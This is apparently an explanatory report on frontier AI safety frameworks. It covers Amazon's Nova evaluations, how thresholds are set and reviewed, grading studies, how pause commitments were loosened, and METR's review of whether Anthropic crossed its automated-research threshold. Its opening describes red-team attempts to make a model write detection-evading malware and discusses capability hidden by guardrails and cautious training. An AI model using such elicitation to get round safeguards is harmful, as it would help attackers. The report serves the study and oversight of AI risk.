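Amazon's internal cybersecurity teams tested Premier by trying to get it to write malware that security software would not detect. They also gave it old versions of open-source programs to see whether it could find flaws that developers had since fixed. The teams concluded that Premier met Amazon's safety requirements. Krishna and colleagues support this conclusion by citing the model's guardrails, which stopped the conversation when it reached advanced ways of avoiding detection.

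Guardrails can make a model safer to release, but they do not show that it lacks the ability to help an attacker. The same problem affects Premier's results on 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. In one challenge, Amazon's filters blocked the model before it could finish its attack. Krishna and colleagues attribute other failures to the model's training to be cautious rather than to a lack of knowledge. If they are right, the low score understates what a user could do with the model after removing that training. If the model instead lacked the knowledge, it was less cautious than they think, but its score is better evidence that it was below the threshold.

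METR raised the issue of active filters only for the simulations it reviewed. An outside reviewer of the cyber tests might have asked Amazon to repeat them without filters.

Lite did better on the challenges than the older models, Nova Pro and Premier. Without guidance, it solved four of the 40 challenges (10%), while Pro and Premier each solved one (2.5%). With guidance, it solved 15%, compared with 7.5%. Krishna and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 7.5%, but they mean percentage points. Their figure understates the fourfold increase in challenges solved without guidance, though with such small numbers the increase may be partly due to luck.

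Red teams then tried Lite on Hack The Box, a platform with simulated company networks. They let the model work alone, gave it more context where it failed, and then had people work alongside it. Krishna and colleagues report a marginal improvement in cloud security, within 10% of the human baseline. They conclude that Lite did not give moderately skilled attackers enough help to find and exploit valuable new flaws. They name no outside reviewer for these tests, and in their acknowledgements they thank METR and Nemesys only for reviews on automated research and on weapons.

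### Below a threshold or safe to release

In the introductions to both evaluations, Amazon's researchers write that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release with its current safeguards. In its statement on Lite, METR gives an opinion on one threshold. It does not say that the model is safe to release, and it does not mention the safeguards, weapons or cyberattacks.

A model below every threshold can still be dangerous, perhaps because a threshold is too high or because nobody set one for the relevant harm. Amazon itself thought that Lite's radiological uplift called for more protection. Adequate safeguards can also make a model above a threshold safe enough to release.

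Krishna and colleagues conclude that Lite is safe for release "in accordance with" the framework, which may mean only that it is below all three thresholds. If so, METR's opinion supports the claim about automated research, and Nemesys's supports the claim about weapons, with some doubt about the radiological domain. No published outside opinion supports the claim about cyberattacks.

Amazon has not published an opinion from Nemesys or METR that the models were safe to release, though either may have given Amazon one privately. A reader who saw only the introduction would probably think METR had approved the release.

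Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to an international reporting scheme, similarly describes Nemesys's and METR's work on Premier as "independent verification". The phrase covers two kinds of work. Nemesys chose its own prompts and collected new evidence, whereas METR checked evidence from tests Amazon ran.

### How Amazon makes the decision

When a model crosses a threshold, the testing team sends its report to senior leaders, who must approve the proposed safeguards and consider how Amazon will measure whether these work. The leaders then review the results of the safeguards evaluation and make what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision" on releasing the model.

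For a model below the thresholds, Amazon promises only to review the test results as part of its normal launch process. The framework therefore did not require a special report to senior leaders about either Nova model, even about Nemesys's findings that Premier had a necessary part of a dangerous capability and that Lite improved plans for radiological attacks. Senior leaders may have seen these findings anyway, but Krishna and colleagues do not describe who approved either release.

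The testing team has considerable influence because it decides whether the special report is necessary. Amazon says it works with outside firms and academics to test its models, but it does not promise an outside review before each release. Its central Responsible AI governance team works with other teams to keep policies consistent and up to date. Teams across the company set requirements for the people who build AI systems and assess whether they meet them.

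Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations in connection with the launch of each frontier model. It can do this in ordinary product documentation, such as a service card, which briefly describes a model and its intended uses. The two Nova evaluations are much more detailed than that promise requires. Without them, outsiders would not know about the radiological uplift or the increase in flagged behaviour.

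Amazon thanks METR for its feedback on the draft framework, but does not describe the feedback or say whether Amazon acted on it. The acknowledgement is therefore not evidence that METR thought the threshold for automated research was set at the right level. When METR later assessed Lite, it applied the threshold as Amazon had written it.

### Ergo

On 1 December 2026, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks. No threshold assessment or outside review of Ergo was publicly known as of 5 December 2026. Ergo outperformed every other open-weight model that Amazon tried on a set of its own tasks kept out of the training data. Anyone can download the weights from Amazon's *Ergo* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reported that the licence allows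 organisations to run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, subject to an acceptable use policy.

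## How does checking the evidence differ from checking the threshold?

In an evidence review, the reviewer checks whether the evidence puts a model above or below a given threshold, while in a threshold review, they check whether the threshold itself is clear, testable and set where the danger begins. METR did an evidence review when it agreed that Nova 2.0 Lite was below the threshold Amazon had written for automated AI research. Its published statement gave no opinion on whether Amazon had chosen the right threshold.

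A reviewer can ask five questions about a developer's verdict on a model:

| Question | Kind of review | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run the tests properly? | Evidence | The scores may be too low or too high |
| Do the results support the verdict? | Evidence | The model may be on the other side of the threshold |
| Is the threshold clear enough to yield a verdict? | Threshold | Two careful reviewers could reach opposite verdicts |
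| Is the threshold set where serious harm begins? | Threshold | A model below it may be dangerous, or a model above it harmless |
| Are the promised safeguards enough? | Safeguards | A model above the threshold may do harm in spite of them |

A verdict can be right even if the developer's evidence for it is weak. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

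METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic could not answer this objection with a better survey, because the objection was about what Anthropic should have been looking for. A review of the evidence can become a review of the threshold if the reviewer understands the danger well enough to see that the developer is watching for only part of it.

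Because the wording of Amazon's weapons threshold is unclear, two reviewers could accept every number in Nemesys's study of Nova 2.0 Lite and still disagree about whether help with plans for a radiological attack crosses it. Clearer wording, rather than more testing, would settle the disagreement.

A clear threshold can still be in the wrong place. If a company promises to act when a model scores 80% on some benchmark, everyone can tell when the promise takes effect, but the danger may begin at 60%. A promise to act "as soon as the model becomes dangerous" puts the threshold in the right place, but nobody can test whether a model has crossed it.

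Safeguards need a separate review because a company can set a sensible threshold, notice that a model has crossed it, and still protect the model badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies. None of the companies set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to get round them may succeed, and none proved that its safeguards would be sufficient.

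### A true verdict against the wrong line

The next table shows what follows when a developer declares a model below its threshold. In it, "badly placed" means that the threshold is set too high, which is more dangerous than setting it too low.

| | Threshold well placed | Threshold badly placed |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict sound** | The model lacks the dangerous ability, and the evidence shows this | The verdict is true, but the model may already be dangerous |
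| **Verdict unsound** | The model may have the dangerous ability, and better tests could reveal it | The model may be dangerous, and better tests would only show which side of the wrong line it is on |

Suppose a model's ability runs from 0 to 100 and serious harm becomes possible at 50. Before any tests, a reader considers every level equally likely, so the chance that the model is dangerous is 50%. A flawless review then proves the model is below the developer's threshold. If the threshold is 50, the chance of danger falls to zero. If it is 60, the chance falls to 10 in 60, or about 17%. If it is 90, the chance falls to 40 in 90, or about 44%. The review is equally good in each case, but with a threshold of 90 the reader learns very little about whether the model is safe.

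Reviewers can partly make up for a threshold that is too high by reporting how far below it the model is. METR's verdict that Nova 2.0 Lite is below Amazon's threshold is more reassuring because Amazon published examples of the model failing at ordinary engineering tasks. But a reviewer could also truthfully say "below" of a model that did nine tenths of a laboratory's research, since Amazon's threshold requires all of it.

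A threshold can also be too low, and Anthropic came to think this of its 2023 replication threshold. A threshold that is too low can cause false alarms, and after a few of them, a developer's staff may take the next one less seriously.

An error in testing and an error in the threshold can also cancel out. If testers overestimate a model's capabilities and the threshold is too high, the company may add safeguards that the model needs. Correcting only the testing would then make the company less cautious, even though its evidence had improved.

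### Who can say how much risk is acceptable?

Checking the evidence is largely technical. The reviewer needs to know how to get the best performance out of a model, how to read its transcripts and how much a small sample can prove. This still takes judgement, but two competent reviewers with the same access should usually come close to agreeing.

Deciding where to set a threshold also requires knowledge of the world outside the laboratory. For a weapons threshold, someone has to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack, what stops them now and what a model would change. A machine-learning engineer may know little about this. Biologists and intelligence agencies know more, though some of what they know is secret.

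Even with all the evidence, someone must decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a model at a proposed threshold would create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. Specialists can argue about whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, but their expertise is not enough to settle whether faster medical research is worth 100 expected deaths a year. Nor is it enough to settle whether a small chance of a million deaths is worse than 100 certain ones.

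The answer may also depend on who bears the risk. Freese argues in *The Threshold Problem* (2026) that deciding what risk other people must live with is a political judgement, even when it is supported by numbers. The people who benefit if a company goes ahead may not be the people harmed if it is wrong, and the person weighing the benefit against the harm may have billions invested in continuing.

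One company's decision also covers only part of the risk the public faces. If ten companies each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster a year, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is about 1%. Each company could consider its own share tolerable even if no one has decided that the total is tolerable.

Companies give little sign of having consulted the public about how much risk to tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that documented how the company had made that decision. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for mentioning research and industry forums as sources for its thresholds.

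In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic recommends that third parties govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it suggests that independent bodies such as auditors could hold developers to high standards through voluntary arrangements. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on the choices of both the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

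Expert reviewers also lack this authority. METR may know more than a government about what a model can do, but nobody elected it to accept risks for the public. A government would have a more legitimate claim to set the threshold, but its officials would still depend on technical advice, much of it from the companies.

### The case for leaving thresholds to developers

Developers can reply that they know their systems best. They see new models months before outsiders do, and they know which tests have stopped working and which safeguards they could build. An outside body might set a threshold that sounds sensible, but no existing test could detect whether a model had crossed it.

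They can also say that a threshold written before anyone has seen the dangerous ability is partly a guess. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that crossing a threshold would be clear and would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

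If every change needed outside approval, developers might have to keep using thresholds they knew were wrong. Anthropic had a smaller, internal version of this problem under its first policy, which had the board approve specific tests in advance. It ended this practice in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical.

These are good reasons to let developers draft thresholds and propose changes, but weaker reasons to let them approve their own drafts. Knowing how a model works does not entitle a company to decide how much danger other people should accept. A company with money at stake can also easily interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favour. Developers could draft the thresholds and supply the evidence, while outsiders decide how much risk the thresholds may allow. This would be slower, and the outsiders would sometimes make mistakes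 because they know less than the developers.

### Advice before publication

Outsiders have the best chance of changing a threshold while the company is still drafting it. Changing a sentence is easy then, whereas a later change may delay a product or look like an admission of error. METR commented on Amazon's draft, and SaferAI, a nonprofit where Stelling and all their co-authors worked, helped the technology company G42 write its framework.

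The public usually cannot see what such advisers recommended or whether the company acted on it. A company may thank an adviser who wanted a much lower threshold in the same words as one who suggested only a minor wording change. Companies could inform the public better by publishing the advice along with their replies.

Advising a company can also make it harder to assess later. Stelling and colleagues ranked G42 third of the twelve and disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The high grade may mean that G42 took good advice, but a framework SaferAI helped write was also likely to reflect the graders' own views on what a framework should contain.

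### Sixty-five criteria and twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed severe risks for decades. They translated it into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups:

- identifying risks
- analysing and evaluating them
- treating them, which includes security and safeguards
- governing the process, which includes oversight and audit.

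The study scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment). A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher first assessed three of the groups of criteria, and another first assessed governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent. The study gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores across the twelve companies.

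Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, which was also Amazon's score. The scores measure how closely companies meet a deliberately ambitious standard, not how much of the danger they have removed. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so much of the improvement would require only promises that some company has already made.

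Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for stating their thresholds in numbers. None defined the risk it would tolerate as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. Without a stated level of tolerable risk, a reviewer cannot calculate whether a threshold is too high.

Amazon's result shows that a total score can reveal little about a particular threshold. The company scored highest for describing how it secures its models, because it gave nearly three pages of detail, but scored only 11% for identifying risks. Neither score indicates whether Amazon should set its threshold as late as the point where AI can replace its researchers entirely.

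Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a framework contained a process, not whether the process was any good. A company could score highly for defining its thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Detecting this would have required internal documents and data on how well the company's protections work. Their study thoroughly reviews whether thresholds are clear and whether companies justify them, but does not assess where they should be set.

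They also graded companies on their documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework could score below a careless one with a long framework.

### The panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert opinion. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index's fourth edition in July 2026. It collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in six areas. The institute averaged their grades and kept individual grades confidential.

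One of the six areas is safety frameworks. The table compares those grades with the overall scores from Stelling and colleagues, for the companies at the top of their list and for xAI.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
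| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two assessments produce almost the same order, but they are not fully independent, because the institute divides frameworks into the same four parts as Stelling and colleagues. In some cases they graded different documents, since Anthropic rewrote its policy between the two assessments.

The experts could choose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so they could mark a company down for a threshold they thought too high, but the averaged letter grades do not show whether they did. The institute's main recommendations are about how thresholds are worded. It wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable and divide them into tiers of risk. It wants Anthropic to replace descriptions with numbers tied to risk, but it does not propose the numbers.

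Anterola and colleagues, who propose a common minimum for the industry, come closer to reviewing where thresholds should be set. They criticise companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. But their minimum for automated AI research is the least that three companies have already accepted, which does not show that the danger begins there. A full review would instead start with what people could do with a model just below the threshold, estimate the harm, and have someone with the authority to accept that harm decide whether to do so.

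### How a promise can loosen

A threshold review can go out of date quickly, because the developer can change what it promised. It can reword the threshold, or keep the wording and require weaker safeguards. It can also judge its risks against those of its rivals, so that its standard falls when their standards fall, even if its framework stays the same.

Google DeepMind reworded its thresholds in 2025. The earlier version described AI progress "substantially accelerating" from the rates of 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The next version compared progress only with "historical rates" and dropped the example. Google DeepMind also merged two cyber thresholds, which had included numerical benchmarks, into a single description. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's scores for this.

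Anthropic's policy used to have a clause that let the company weaken its safeguards. In the original 2023 policy, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, according to Williams and Freund. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

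Comparisons with rivals also appear in other frameworks. OpenAI's framework allows the company to consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025. The reasoning is that if a dangerous ability is already widely available, withholding one more model achieves little.

But every company can apply the same reasoning. If each new model is allowed to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the risk could more than double after 15 releases, even though each company added only a little. A fixed standard would prevent this, but the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that a company that kept to one might lose ground to rivals with weaker safeguards.

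Under its current policy, Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' level of protection if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would delay its own work until it could match them. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its work. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

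### The dispute over version 3

The best-known revision of a framework came in February 2026, when version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's protections kept the risk "below acceptable levels".

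Anthropic attributes the change to a combination of three problems: ambiguous test results made it hard to convince others of the danger, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest requirements were very hard for one company to meet alone. As an example of the last problem, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it says this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

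Williams and Freund compare the new version with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and later used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer Anthropic's decision to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

They also identify what the public lost when Anthropic changed its policy. The old policy started from strong protections, which Anthropic could lower if its rivals were careless, while the new one starts from weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. A pause would also have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and it might have spurred others to act. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptably high while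 defending the model's release would not have the same effect.

Other critics were concerned less with the new wording than with Anthropic's ability to change the old wording. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments, and some concluded that all AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Williams and Freund point out that the promise had always been conditional, but agree that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. It reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, which its experts called a "moving goalpost".

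Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause, partly because they already doubted that it would do so. A later development complicates that view. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic was evidently willing to hold back products without a promise requiring it. But the old promise covered development as well as release, and it gave outsiders advance notice of when to expect a pause.

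Anthropic's revisions don't look like a simple attempt to avoid its own thresholds. The company reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026 and still declared in November that it had met the threshold, although it did not think its newest model had done so by itself, as Zinner reported.

### Notice and consent

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice. It also does not need consent from anyone outside its governing bodies.

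The trust has more power over who reviews Anthropic's risk reports than over the thresholds in its policy. Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of external reviewers, but it still only has to consult the trust about a new threshold. The trust has indirect influence over new thresholds because it appoints some of the directors who vote on them.

External reviewers of a risk report must assess its information, its reasoning and what Anthropic left out of the public version. Anthropic does not require them to assess whether its thresholds are set at the right level. They may still comment on this, since only confidentiality limits what they can publish. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its own procedures, and Anthropic specifies that this review does not cover "substantive outcomes".

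Anthropic makes changes to its policy easy to find. It publishes marked-up comparisons of recent versions, and the policy includes a log explaining the changes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has sections on the two thresholds the company had changed since the previous report. Outsiders can therefore criticise a change, though usually only after it has taken effect. They may also disagree with Anthropic about how important it is. In the log, Anthropic describes the April changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledges that the new wording for automated AI research was partly a substantive change.

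Other companies have explained less. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework left updates to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had a good reason to remove the thresholds, but without an explanation, outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing them.

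A developer could remove much of this doubt by announcing changes in advance and, for a period, judging its models against both the old and new wording. If the results agreed, the change would not immediately affect the developer's obligations. If a model was above the old threshold but below the new one, the developer would have to explain why the model no longer needed the promised safeguards.

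## What happened when Anthropic reached its AI research threshold?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In February, it had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the evidence several times between February and November, at first mostly from documents and later with extensive access to the company's internal data.

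### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's February risk report focused on the automation of AI research. Automating many other kinds of research could also be dangerous, but Anthropic's staff understand AI research best, and the company treated it as an early proxy for the others. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and concluded that neither this model nor any less capable one was close to automating research in an important field.

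Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the claim about entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

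METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains why this survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was almost zero. Even if all 16 answers had been in this category, they would not have ruled out a substantial risk.

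The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and first sentence that Anthropic would use it to decide whether stricter safeguards applied, and a heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it didn't ask anyone who had underestimated the model to reconsider. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But it doubted that employees could judge the question well, because it had found such judgements unreliable in controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

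Two other objections would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had given no argument that AI would automate AI research before, say, dangerous work in biology. It had also considered only full automation. METR described a case in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people still choose the direction. Progress could then speed up enormously even though the model had not fully replaced anyone. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was far from full automation, but was unsure whether this was enough to call the risk low.

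METR accepted the overall conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. That is good evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

### The two versions of the review

METR published two reviews of the risk report. It first assessed the report as it stood on 27 April. In the updated review, it assumed corrections that it expected Anthropic to make after reading the original review.

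The main difference concerns one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted, who never directly answered the question about the threshold. "None of the participants" was therefore inaccurate. The other fifteen participants had put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up. METR called this a significant issue in the original and removed it, along with a minor issue, from the update. METR kept all its other objections and its verdict that the evidence was inadequate but the conclusion was probably right.

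METR recommends the original to readers because it describes the report that Anthropic submitted for review. The correction made the survey's result more accurate but did not improve the survey itself. For future surveys, METR suggested asking more people, letting them enter any percentage, and using neutral wording. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning, such as how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient.

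### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By the summer, tests of models had become less useful for ruling out automation. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities, so METR relied partly on background trends and information from Anthropic.

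Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. By then, its threshold depended mainly on whether AI was doubling the pace of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's production systems and that AI had made internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low". ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic as less confident in that rating, because the company's best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

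METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic expressed more doubt. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic still said exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

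A company working at 1.97 times the usual pace makes 23.6 months of ordinary progress in a year, compared with 24 months at twice the pace. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart, so "less than a factor of 2" was true of the estimate but misled readers about how close it was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. It concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration but agreed that the risk had been low. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

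Meanwhile, Anthropic had continued to release models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described their contribution to research as "in line with current trends". This was compatible with a doubling, because a model can be on trend even if the trend has become much steeper.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's larger assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, but they neither requested nor received access to those models.

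The unreleased models mattered because their scores showed whether the acceleration had lasted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos class, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal scores fitted that explanation much less well. METR could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it.

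The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Calculation | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
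| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Changing the assumed distribution alone could produce almost any figure between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The lower result for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

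Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. This is a particular problem when applying the result to the threshold, because METR's baseline was an average that included the slow period, while Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest it had sustained before AI contributed much. A doubling against METR's baseline could therefore be less than a doubling against Anthropic's.

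All these figures concern well-specified tasks with checkable answers. Some news coverage omitted that qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute alone did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate was subjective and had substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

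Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more of them. AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

The 80% figure matters because Anthropic's threshold also compares the current pace with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old one to be double what it would have been without AI.

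That calculation assumes that Anthropic could have kept up its old pace without AI. If good ideas are becoming harder to find, its pace without AI might have dropped, and AI's contribution would be larger than the calculation suggests. Whether the same measurements put the company above or below the threshold therefore depends on how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

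Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thought the threshold had already been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also argued that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast.

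In Anthropic's example, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows threefold, as it normally does, efficiency has to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three years of normal improvement in one year.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

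rate of discovery ∝ √(L × K)

where L is the amount of research labour and K is the computing power for experiments. If K does not change, L has to grow ninefold to triple the rate. Cotra puts the required increase in the rate at two to three times, which gives a four- to ninefold increase in labour. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

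Anthropic's employees had reported something similar in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement is suggestive, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's result depends heavily on how much computing power matters. The two figures are at least compatible, since a researcher can work 12 times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

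If the gains compound, each model will speed up work on the next by more than the last one did. According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation from this would put superintelligence less than a year away. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A less obvious bottleneck could still exist, and outsiders cannot examine how METR reached its finding because Anthropic redacted the details.

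### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the material it could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers go faster.

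This reason is plausible, because a description of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to any rival, and if rivals copied the methods, the danger the threshold is meant to detect would spread. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

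Because of the redactions, readers can see only the benchmark analysis, which by itself is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR based its greater confidence on evidence that readers cannot see. Even with that evidence, readers might still have been uncertain, since METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

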